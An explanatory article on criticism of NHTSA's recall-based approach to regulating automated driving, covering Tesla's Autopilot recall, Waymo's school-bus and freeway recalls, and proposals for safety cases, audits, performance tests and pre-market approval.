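# Criticism of NHTSA's recall-based approach to regulating automated driving

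## How does the United States regulate driving software?

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the US agency that sets safety standards for new motor vehicles, investigates defects and oversees recalls. It does not approve vehicles or their software before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the standards, and if driving software later proves unsafe, NHTSA acts mainly by investigating and pressing for a recall. Critics of this arrangement complain that dangerous faults come to light only once the software is in use on public roads. They include safety advocates, some scholars and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal body that investigates crashes.

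### Standards and self-certification

NHTSA's powers come from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Vehicle Safety Act). Congress passed it unanimously, as the legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst recount in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017). The act authorized a new agency to issue federal safety standards, which are binding rules on how a new vehicle or part must perform. Each standard must be practicable and objective and must meet a need for safety. Dozens now exist, including ones for brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts and airbags.

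Under self-certification, the manufacturer, not the government, declares that a vehicle meets these standards. According to NHTSA's 2017 guide *Understanding NHTSA's Regulatory Tools*, the agency tests some vehicles from the fleet for compliance, but a manufacturer has to approach it beforehand only if a design breaks a standard or might do so. The manufacturer can then ask for an exemption, an official interpretation or a change in the rule. Peter Simshauser, NHTSA's chief counsel, justified this approach in remarks published in Mobility Engineering Technology's *WCX*, saying that performance standards are the best way to regulate because they let companies decide how to meet them. European governments check vehicles before they reach the market. *Regulating Robotaxis*, a 2026 law review article, describes this difference as real but often overstated.

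No federal safety standard yet governs how software must drive, so a manufacturer can fully certify a vehicle whose driving software has passed no federal driving test. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *Here's Where Federal Automated Driving Law Stands*, noted at the end of 2024 that the standards covered brakes, lights and occupant protection, among other things, but did not explicitly state how an automated driving system had to perform. In autumn 2026, NHTSA still listed a rule on assessing automated driving at the "prerule" stage in the federal regulatory agenda, with a first request for comments due in October, and wrote that there was "no uniform approach" to such assessment. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, said in an interview in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that officials aimed to finish the first behavioral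 requirements before President Trump's term ends. The proposals covered in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) concern equipment.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

NHTSA classifies driving software using a six-level scale from the engineering body SAE International. Driver assistance (Level 2), which millions of cars have, controls both steering and speed, but a human must supervise it constantly. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) does all of the driving, at least under set conditions. At Level 3, a human must be ready to take over on request. Level 4 systems, which include today's robotaxis, don't need a human on standby. A Level 5 system would work everywhere, but no company sells one.

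Those set conditions are the system's operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances for which its makers designed it. A robotaxi that can handle the streets of Phoenix may not be able to drive safely in a snowstorm. With driver assistance, much also depends on the driver. *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) cites studies in which drivers grew less vigilant, failed to supervise the system or relied on it too heavily. One remedy researchers recommend is driver monitoring, which uses sensors in the steering wheel or a camera to check whether the driver is paying attention.

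Product names don't reliably indicate whether a system is driver assistance or automated driving. At the end of 2024, for example, Smith classed Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" as Level 2, which is driver assistance.

### What counts as a safety defect

A manufacturer must recall a vehicle that violates a federal safety standard or has a safety defect, which is a fault that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. The defect rule applies even if the vehicle meets every standard, and even where no standard exists. No federal standard covers automated driving, so NHTSA regulates driving software almost entirely through the defect rule.

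In the statute, Congress defined "defect" circularly, as "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material." The working definition comes largely from lawsuits of the 1970s, which NHTSA (2016) summarized in an enforcement bulletin on automated technology. In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation. "Significant" means only more than trivial, and depends on factors such as the failure rate of comparable parts, the importance of the part and the severity of the harm. NHTSA does not have to find the engineering cause. Failures count even when the owner misused the vehicle, provided the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. This rule is relevant to drivers who stop watching the road while driver assistance is on.

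The agency must then show that the defect is related to safety, which generally requires a likelihood of a non-negligible number of future crashes, injuries or deaths. For grave hazards, the threshold is close to zero. In a 1977 case about carburetors that could set an engine on fire, the court considered even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries unreasonably large. A defect that makes the driver lose control can count as safety-related no matter how few accidents are expected.

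NHTSA regards software, including updates that a manufacturer supplies after the sale, as vehicle equipment. It also considers a software hazard with a known cause to be a defect even if nothing has yet gone wrong on the road, so it can legally act before a crash. But it must first learn of the fault, and because manufacturers do not submit driving software for approval, it mostly does so from vehicles already in use.

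### How a recall happens

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, which does this work, had a little over 90 staff in 2020. It starts from complaints and company data. According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), the office receives more than 6,000 public complaints a month, along with quarterly data from manufacturers, including deaths, injuries and warranty claims.

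NHTSA also collects crash reports on driving software under a standing order it first issued in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), requires the makers and operators it names to report certain crashes if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before impact. They must report within five days if someone dies or goes to a hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also covers crashes in which a vehicle is towed, and companies must report lesser crashes monthly, generally those with more than $1,000 in property damage. A company that fails to report risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. Consumer Reports objected to the 2025 version because it no longer requires makers to report driver-assistance crashes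 when the only trigger is that the car needed a tow.

These reports can alert the agency to a problem, but they are a bad way to rank companies. On its page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA warns that companies do not have to disclose how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. It also warns that a maker whose cars transmit little data may never learn of a crash. When Smith wrote, Tesla accounted for the overwhelming majority of driver-assistance reports, and he attributed this at least partly to its advanced telematics.

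NHTSA staff decide whether a pattern deserves a formal investigation. They rank each possible defect on a grid of severity and frequency. The agency told car owners in *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall* that it doesn't need a set number of complaints before it investigates.

An investigation normally opens with a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA sends the maker a letter asking for technical documents and records of claims. NHTSA's slides on the process give a target of four months for this stage. NHTSA can then close the case or move it to an engineering analysis, which has a target of 12 months and in which investigators may run their own tests and question rival makers. If they find enough evidence and the maker still has not acted, a panel of agency experts may review the file before NHTSA sends a letter requesting a recall. If the maker refuses, NHTSA can formally decide that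 a defect exists and order the recall. The Justice Department can go to court to compel a recall.

This is seldom necessary, because the maker must file a defect report with NHTSA within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, of a safety defect. The report describes the defect, the affected vehicles, the risk and the planned remedy, and NHTSA's recall staff check it for completeness. The maker must notify owners within 60 days, provide the remedy free of charge and report for at least six quarters how many vehicles it has fixed. Federal law does not require owners to have the work done. If the remedy looks inadequate, NHTSA can open a new investigation into the recall.

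People call most recalls voluntary because the maker files its report before NHTSA has made any finding. In 2019 the agency oversaw 966 recalls and needed only 88 formal investigations. It labels a recall "influenced" if the maker acted at its urging during or after an investigation, but the maker's obligations are the same either way, so "voluntary" indicates only who acted first. In a typical recent case, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Avride's automated driving system in May 2026 after identifying 16 crashes, and in August, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, Avride filed a recall to update the software in 223 vehicles.

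### The NTSB and the states

People often confuse NHTSA with the NTSB, which also investigates crashes, at its own discretion. Unlike NHTSA, the NTSB is not part of the Department of Transportation. After an investigation, it can recommend action to NHTSA or a carmaker, but it cannot write rules or order a recall.

States have more real authority. They license drivers, set the rules of the road, register vehicles and can declare an individual car unroadworthy. Once a federal safety standard is in effect, states may not impose a different standard on the same aspect of a vehicle's performance, but this limit doesn't apply where no federal standard exists. The gap in the federal rules on automated driving has therefore left room for state rules, which vary. California wrote rules specifically for robotaxis, while Arizona applied its existing ride-hailing rules. Smith points out that a future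 federal standard on automated driving could arguably displace some of this state law. In state courts, a judge or jury may generally find a product defective even if it met every federal standard.

### Why NHTSA came to rely on recalls

According to Mashaw and Harfst, Congress meant the agency created under the 1966 Act to regulate mainly by writing rules that would force carmakers to develop safety technology they would not have pursued on their own. Congress added the recall power "almost as an afterthought."

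The courts upset that plan. Carmakers could challenge a standard before anyone had tried to comply with it, and NHTSA lost six of the ten such cases decided between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was feasible, which the agency could hardly supply for technology it was trying to bring into existence. Over roughly the same years, NHTSA won several recall cases, including the ones about wheels and carburetors.

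The ignition interlock, which kept a car from starting until its occupants had buckled up, appeared in 1974 models after a court struck down most of a broader rule on automatic restraints but left the interlock provision in place. Motorists were furious, and Congress banned mandatory interlocks and seat-belt buzzers that sounded for more than eight seconds. The same amendments strengthened recalls by requiring carmakers to repair defects for free, doubling fines and giving NHTSA subpoena power. By the mid-1980s the agency had largely stopped writing major new standards. It resumed rulemaking around the turn of the century, under pressure from Congress, but mostly required technology that carmakers were already installing.

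The law professor Cary Coglianese disputed this history before the Senate in 2013. He said that claims that rulemaking has stalled rest most often on this one case study, and he argued that the figures do not show a slowdown in rules or a surge in recalls. Mashaw and Harfst reply, in effect, that a count of rules does not show how little the later ones required. The courts are also only part of the explanation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, found that NHTSA had not consistently followed good scheduling practice when it drafted rules that Congress had ordered.

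NHTSA itself wrote in the 2017 guide that rulemaking "generally takes the longest time to complete" of all its tools. In the 2016 bulletin, it explained that it traditionally sets a standard only after a new technology is "developed and proven." As a result, while driving software is still being proven on public roads, the defect power is NHTSA's main binding check on how the software drives.

Mashaw and Harfst doubt that recalls have done much for safety overall. They cite a 2008 federal survey that attributed 2.4 percent of crashes to vehicle failures and about 95 percent to driver error and road conditions, though they also mention an econometric model in which recalling a car model cut its accidents by about a tenth. The survey's proportions reflect human driving. When software does the driving, a missed red light or a bad lane change is the software's error rather than the driver's.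 It may be a defect, and the maker may have to recall every vehicle that runs the same code.

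## Do recalls make driving software safe?

Critics make several complaints about NHTSA's recalls, some better supported than others. Many date from December 2023, when Tesla recalled more than two million cars over Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. In The Star's *Tesla critics say the Autopilot recall fixes don’t go far enough*, William Wallace of Consumer Reports said that Tesla should have acted at least five years earlier and that NHTSA needed a "greater practical ability to force recalls when a company drags its feet." Others thought the recall was too narrow. Michael Brooks, head of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, welcomed the new restrictions but saw no fix for Autopilot's repeated failures to detect and respond to emergency workers.

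Critics also distrust how regulators and companies settle on a remedy. Missy Cummings, a George Mason University professor who has worked for NHTSA, called the Autopilot recall "a good initial step" but doubted that Tesla would go beyond what regulators required. For example, she wanted drivers to earn access to Autopilot with good scores on Tesla's internal monitoring. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on autonomous-vehicle safety for about 30 years, is more concerned with what happens after a company announces a fix. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he asked how outsiders can know that the fix works when they have only the company's word for it. Another question is whether NHTSA has enough staff and expertise to check.

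### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with automatic steering, which Tesla calls Autosteer. NHTSA investigated it for two years, reviewing roughly 1,000 crashes. According to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*, the agency found that the system gave drivers a false sense of security and that they could easily misuse it in situations it might not handle safely. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) later reported that foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. The complaint that the recall came too late is fair in this case, since people had died before it.

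Tesla filed the recall on December 12, 2023. It covered 2,031,220 cars from model years 2012 to 2024, and Tesla described the defect as controls that might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse." The filing followed "discussions with NHTSA," according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla disagreed with the agency's findings in its defect notice but agreed to add more warnings.

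According to the recall report, which Teslarati quoted, the update made visual alerts more prominent and simplified switching Autosteer on and off. It also added checks when the driver engaged Autosteer, used it away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly failed to stay attentive would eventually lose the use of Autosteer.

On April 25, 2024, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy is adequate. The agency listed 20 crashes that happened after Tesla's recall update. Tesla had told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. Tesla had also sent out other updates that seemed to address NHTSA's concerns, and the agency wanted to know why Tesla had not included them in the recall.

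NHTSA gave no crash rate from before Tesla's Autopilot update, so twenty crashes among two million cars do not show that the update failed. The agency's own tests provide stronger evidence. *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (PropertyCasualty360, 2024) reports that with the cabin camera obscured, testers could find no difference between the old and new software in when driver warnings began. If the update made warnings start sooner, that improvement therefore seems to have depended on the camera, which software cannot add to a car that lacks one. Tesla wrote that the new controls would vary "depending on vehicle hardware."

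More than two and a half years later, NHTSA appears not to have announced a result. Tesla had installed the update on about 90 percent of affected cars by the first quarterly report and on 2,007,492, or 98.8 percent, by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Those figures count installations and don't measure whether the update made drivers pay more attention.

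### Waymo and school buses

Alphabet's Waymo is the leading operator of paid robotaxi rides in the United States. By its own account, its trouble with school buses began with a software release on August 20, 2025, that changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. Waymo explained the fault in its defect report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A car would stop or slow for a school bus, the software would wrongly calculate that the car was in the bus's way, and the car would drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

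NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, 2025, after a media report that a Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around a bus while students were getting off. Nobody was hurt. The agency had only one incident on file, but it wrote in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that others had probably occurred already, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. This counts against the claim that NHTSA waits for harm, but the agency still acted only after the fault had appeared on public roads, and it learned of the fault from the media. Its standing order on crash reports did not cover the incident because the car had not hit anything.

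Waymo had already found the fault and was working on a fix. It updated every affected car between November 5 and November 17. A week later Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, emailed the company about 19 violations that Austin's school district had documented. In the email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Topka asked whether Waymo would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested, and whether it planned to file a recall. Waymo declined to stop, according to the district's police chief. On December 10 it filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, and reported 12 citations and no collisions.

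By then, every car had been running the new software for at least three weeks, so the recall did not change how the cars drove. It did put Waymo's explanation on the public record and commit the company to a specific remedy that NHTSA could later examine.

The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary facts about one in Austin on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and no crash occurred.

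A human error of this kind differs from the software fault Waymo had described in its recall report, and correcting the software's calculation would not have prevented it. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman also argues that Waymo's explanation does not fit the videos, because many of the cars did not visibly stop or even slow down. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

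In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the school bus violations NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said its software fix was fully in place. This is good evidence that the fix was incomplete. It doesn't show that the fix had no effect, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the period after the fix was much longer.

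Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and citations depend on someone detecting the violation. Koopman notes that most of the reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas Atlanta relies on witnesses.

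### Waymo's other recalls in 2026

Waymo filed at least four more recalls in 2026. On April 20 an unoccupied car entered a flooded road in San Antonio, and Waymo filed a recall ten days later, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road*. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) lists 3,791 vehicles in the recall.

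In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles that might enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. It began updating them on June 16, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight similar incidents between October 1 and November 6, when Waymo sent out another update. A few days later, three more of its cars drove into freeway lanes that workers had closed with cones.

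California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety." Days later, on November 19, Waymo filed two recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put the number of vehicles at 4,488, Waymo's whole driverless fleet. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, Waymo said that the closed-lane problem had caused no reported collisions or injuries and that the company was still developing a remedy.

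These cases support the complaint that recalls deal with one behavior at a time. Each recall covered a specific situation, and none required Waymo to show that its cars could handle others. The freeway case also shows that a recall differs from an order to stop, because the state, not the recall, took Waymo's cars off the freeways while the fault remained.

### Does NHTSA have the capacity?

In its 2016 bulletin, NHTSA promised to take "the necessary steps" if it needed more expertise to judge automated technology. In 2020, its defects office had about 90 people to cover all kinds of vehicles and faults. At least two preliminary evaluations of driving software have run far past the four-month target. The one on school buses lasted more than a year before NHTSA replaced it with the recall query. NHTSA opened another, into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, in 2022 and closed it only in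 July 2026, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

Slow investigations don't prove that the office is short of people, since the evidence may be hard to interpret or the company may be slow to supply it. A delay also doesn't always leave a serious hazard on the road. NHTSA closed the braking case because it had found little demonstrated danger to drivers. But software changes quickly, so by the time a long investigation ends, the cars may be running a different version from the one that prompted it.

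NHTSA can also apply pressure without a recall. In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, called on companies to stop their self-driving vehicles from getting in the way of first responders. In a Bloomberg interview that Claims Journal republished, he said emergency crews do not bring extra people to move a stranded car. He planned to meet developers within weeks. A public call is faster than a defect investigation and can address a whole industry at once, but it does not impose the legal duties of a recall.

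### The case for recalls

The legal defense of recalls is strong. In the 2016 bulletin, NHTSA called its enforcement powers "sufficiently general and flexible to keep pace" with automated driving. It warned that a system may pose an unreasonable risk if it lets drivers give up control but doesn't account for inattentive drivers who have to take it back. Tesla recalled Autopilot for much the same defect seven years later. NHTSA already had the power to act and had identified the hazard, so gaps in the law do not explain the delay. Some commenters on the draft bulletin objected that guidance was no substitute for performance standards, and NHTSA agreed that it would also need to write rules.

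In *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls*, Bryant Walker Smith defends recalls by software update, which he calls "virtual recalls," against people who say they are not really recalls. He argues that a company that updates software to fix a safety problem is conducting a recall, and that an easy fix does not make the underlying problem less serious. A virtual recall generally takes none of the owner's time, and Smith expects completion rates to approach "an astounding 100 percent." The Autopilot figures support this expectation.

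Smith also sees risks in speed. A company that discovers a fault may have to decide almost at once whether to disable the feature, limit it or leave it running until a fix is ready, and then how thoroughly to test the fix. He cites Boeing's 737 MAX as a case in which software meant to solve a hardware problem created new ones. An update can repair a company's whole fleet in days, but it can also spread a new fault just as widely. Waymo's school-bus fault arrived in an update.

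### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's main defense is its crash record. Its chief safety officer told the Senate in *Written Testimony* (Peña, 2026) that its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human at the wheel. Compared with human drivers over the same distance and in similar conditions, he said, they had one-tenth as many crashes involving serious injury or worse and one-twelfth as many that injured pedestrians. With the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo also compared insurance claims from its first 25 million miles with those for human-driven cars, and estimated that bodily injury claims were 92 percent lower.

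Peña also said that before Waymo releases software, its staff evaluate the system by 12 methods and a board that includes a co-chief executive makes the final decision. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's safety case program, in which Waymo argues from evidence that its system is safe enough to use, and confirmed that the program followed industry standards. The audit covered Waymo's process and does not establish that any particular fix worked. Waymo used the same process to approve both the August 2025 release and the update that followed it.

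Koopman estimates that Waymo's record around school buses was about ten times worse than that of human drivers. He divided 24 violations in Austin by a local fleet of about 200 cars to get a rate of 12 percent. Human drivers had received more than 7,000 violations in an area of roughly 700,000 residents, and he put their rate at around 1 percent.

This estimate is very rough and probably exaggerates the gap, because it counts cars rather than miles. According to NHTSA's figures from October 2025, Waymo had about 2,000 vehicles driving two million miles a week, or around 1,000 miles each. That is perhaps four times as far as a typical private car travels, so Waymo's rate per mile might be around three times the human rate. Even that would be a poor result, short of the "exceptional driving performance" around school buses that Waymo told an Austin television station it was working toward.

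Waymo's figures and Koopman's can both be right, because they measure different things. Encounters with stopped school buses make up a tiny share of all driving, and a car that illegally passes one usually hits nobody. A fleet could therefore break this law far more often than people do and still have many fewer serious crashes overall. As Koopman notes, Waymo's cars also drove most of those miles on earlier software. Waymo says the fault first appeared in the August 2025 release, so a good record with older versions could not have revealed it.

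The remaining disagreement is about how to compare robotaxis with human drivers. Koopman holds that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in every situation, not just on average. Defect law is closer to his view, since a fault in one situation can require a recall even if the overall record is good. The average still matters for deciding what to do until the fault is fixed. If Waymo's figures are right, taking its cars off the road altogether would probably increase the number of serious crashes, because people would make the same trips in cars with human drivers. Koopman asked only that Waymo keep its cars away from school buses that were loading or unloading until it could prove to school districts that it had solved the problem.

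## Should driving software be approved before it is used on public roads?

The main alternative to relying on recalls is to make companies show that an automated driving system is safe before they deploy it. Proposals range from requiring only a written report to keeping a system off the road until the government approves it.

### Safety reports and safety cases

In 2019, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from every company that tests an automated driving system on public roads. It also asked NHTSA to keep evaluating whether each company's safeguards were adequate. These recommendations followed the NTSB's investigation into the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian whom an Uber test car killed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. NHTSA was already inviting companies to publish self-assessments, but it has not made them mandatory. The recommendations covered only testing, not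 commercial service.

A safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument Waymo already makes for its system, is more demanding than a report because readers can check each claim against its evidence. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill sponsored by the Ohio Republican Bob Latta, would direct NHTSA to require safety cases from manufacturers. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's staff memo *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026), manufacturers would have to write and maintain a safety case that addresses driving performance, emergency vehicles, school buses, local traffic laws and cybersecurity. The memo describes no government approval before launch, so the company would judge its own safety case at that stage.

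A company can also leave out a hazard because nobody there thought of it. In December 2025, a power outage in part of San Francisco disabled traffic signals, and Waymo's cars added to the gridlock because its remote staff could not keep up with the cars' requests for help. Waymo had planned for individual signals to fail, but not for a somewhat wider failure. In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, Smith (2026) points out that a federal advisory committee, of which he was vice-chair, had warned of this problem a year earlier.

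### Independent audits

An outside auditor might catch such gaps. Koopman told a House subcommittee in 2023 that companies should have to follow the safety standards their own industry has written. He helped write one of these, UL 4600, which sets out what a safety case should contain and calls for an independent assessment. It also calls for the company to revise the safety case when the system changes or new evidence comes in.

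NHTSA proposed a voluntary audit program, called AV STEP, in January 2025. Independent assessors would have checked a company's safety case and safety management against industry standards, and NHTSA would have set terms for each participant. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026. According to the law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), NHTSA said that industry comments suggested that few companies would participate, while safety advocates doubted that a voluntary program would be comprehensive enough. Both objections are to the program being voluntary, so they don't apply to a mandatory audit.

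Still, an audit of a company's process, such as TÜV SÜD's of Waymo, cannot guarantee that every release will be free of serious faults.

### Government performance tests

NHTSA now plans to identify "behavioral competencies" that an automated driving system must have and to write tests that measure them. In the Bloomberg interview that Claims Journal republished, Morrison said he wants standards objective enough for a manufacturer to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements." Manufacturers would still certify their own vehicles. The agency will also work with a consortium on national safety standards, according to Smart Cities Dive.

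How approval would work after a software update is less clear. Smith notes that federal safety standards generally apply to new vehicles. A car could therefore pass every test when it was sold and later receive software that drives differently. NHTSA could still treat dangerous behavior as a defect, but it would then be relying on recalls again.

In *Regulating Driving Automation Safety* (Emory Law Journal, 2024), the law professor Matthew Wansley argues that conventional standards have a more basic problem: they test technology in a controlled environment, whereas the safety of driving software depends on how it handles unpredictable situations on real roads. He therefore looks to crash reports, investigations and recalls, which let regulators learn from actual driving.

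Kevin Fodouop, in *The Road to Optimal Safety* (NYU Law Review, 2023), proposes "crash-adaptive regulation," in which NHTSA would use a company's recorded data and simulation tools to work out what went wrong in a crash, and then adjust its standards. One company's crash could lead to a rule for every company, whereas a recall normally binds only the company that files it. But it would still take a crash to expose a fault, so the proposal does not fully answer the critics. NHTSA would also have to revise standards far faster than it ever has.

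### Pre-market approval

Under full pre-market approval, a company would submit its evidence to the government and wait for permission. NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) raised this as one of several powers that Congress might give the agency. Another was authority over software changes after a vehicle is sold, because approving only the first version would leave later ones unchecked.

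In the same document, NHTSA made the case against approval, noting that the Federal Aviation Administration had spent eight years and about 200,000 staff hours certifying the Boeing 787. An agency of NHTSA's size could not do that for every automated driving system, let alone every update. In its 2020 request for comments on a framework for automated driving safety, NHTSA also warned that standards written too early could hold back innovation, because companies would design to meet them even after learning what was safer.

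Free-market critics warn that regulatory delay could lead to more deaths. In 2016 Adam Thierer and Caleb Watney of the Mercatus Center, a research group that favors light regulation, estimated that if regulation slowed the adoption of automated cars by 5 percent, about 15,500 more people would die over 31 years. That estimate assumes the cars are much safer than human drivers, which is what an approval process would be meant to establish. The argument against delay is therefore reasonable for a system with a good record but weak for an unproven one.

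Requiring approval could also delay software fixes. Waymo updated all its cars within two weeks to address the school-bus fault. If a regulator had needed months to approve the new software, the cars would have had to keep running the old version or stop driving. But an earlier update had introduced the fault, and a regulator might have caught it.

California already requires permits for driverless cars, and its experience with the robotaxi company Cruise shows a limit and a benefit of requiring approval. In August 2023, the state cleared Cruise to expand its paid driverless service. In October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise robotaxi then struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. Smith recounts that Cruise showed regulators video of the first collision without mentioning the dragging, and that it later paid a criminal fine. State approval had not prevented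 the injury, but because Cruise needed a permit, California was able to take its driverless cars off the road within weeks by suspending the permit.

### How many miles would prove a system safe?

RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. They used a US death rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles.

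If deaths occur independently at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). For 95 percent confidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers, this chance must be no more than 5 percent at the human death rate. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives n = ln(20)/r. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million miles. If there is one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

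No approval test could cover 275 million miles on a closed track. Waymo's fleet was driving two million miles a week on public roads in October 2025, and at that rate the test would take more than two and a half years. The company would have to deploy its system at scale before it could be approved. It would also release new software during that time, and the miles driven on older versions might no longer be good evidence.

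The calculation weakens companies' own safety assurances just as much. A fleet that killed people at twice the human rate would have about an 80 percent chance of driving its first 10 million miles without a death, so a company that advertises a death-free record over that distance has shown very little about its risk of fatal crashes.

The problem is smaller for more common events. Kalra and Paddock put the rate of reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. Waymo's injury figures are therefore much better evidence than any company's death figures can yet be.

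Tests of a single behavior need even less driving. If software mishandles one school-bus encounter in 100, 300 realistic trials have a 95 percent chance of exposing the fault. So the mileage problem is a strong objection to any test meant to establish overall safety, but it doesn't rule out minimum tests like those NHTSA is planning. The weakness of minimum tests is that they can only cover situations someone has thought to include.

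### Smith on trustworthy companies

Smith told the senators that directly establishing a system's safety takes "literally millions of miles of real-world experience," so regulators need a realistic way to predict it. He thinks the best proxy is the trustworthiness of the company behind the system. He regards the company as the driver, acting through both its software and its remote staff.

*Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026) describes a trustworthy company as one that explains what it is doing, why it thinks this is reasonably safe and why the public can believe it. Such a company markets only what it believes to be safe, admits its limits and failures, supervises its vehicles for as long as they are in use, and makes amends promptly and publicly when something goes wrong. Smith expects it to say what it has learned more broadly from a problem, not just repeatedly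 announce a fix, because "one unforeseen risk points to many more foreseeable risks."

He does not, however, advocate pre-market approval. "Safety is a marriage, not a wedding," he testified, and it cannot be reduced to a one-time test, certification or approval. He wants a safety case to be a "living document" that outsiders question closely and the company routinely updates. He wants Congress to direct and fund proactive federal regulation rather than let companies regulate themselves, and NHTSA to hire technical specialists and people skilled at taking systems apart. He compares the size of the agency's total staff to that of one Amazon warehouse. He also opposes banning automated vehicles, and says people should be "concerned about automated driving but terrified about conventional driving."

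Trustworthiness is hard to measure, and a regulator could mistake good public relations for integrity. Smith's partial answer is that a company's data must be available and verifiable, and must include its failures. The Cruise case supports him on this point, because regulators learned something from the company's omission that they could not have learned from a driving test. But since an honest company can still release faulty software, judging companies can supplement tests of how their cars drive but can't replace them.

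### The SELF DRIVE Act and the states

Besides requiring a safety case, the SELF DRIVE Act would limit state law. Briceno (2026) reported in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* that the bill's backers want national standards that would override state restrictions. In *Center for Auto Safety testimony* (Brooks, 2026), Michael Brooks told Congress that his group had "grave concerns" about the bill's "broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority."

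Smith thinks such preemption is premature at best. He asked the Senate a dozen questions about the bill's wording, including whether a state could still require a robotaxi company to hold the equivalent of a driver's license. Another question concerned two clauses he found hard to reconcile: states could not prohibit a manufacturer from offering an automated vehicle for sale, but they could still enforce laws relating to such sales. He also asked whether manufacturers would have to prove their safety case only once, when a vehicle is new, and whether states could then require them to update it. If manufacturers had to prove it only once and states could not require updates, the bill would create the kind of one-time check he warns against.

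State power is useful in practice. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways while its cars still had the fault. Companies reply that differing state rules make it harder to expand, and Smith agrees that many states would like the federal government to lead. He wants it to write good rules first, and expects that many states would then defer.

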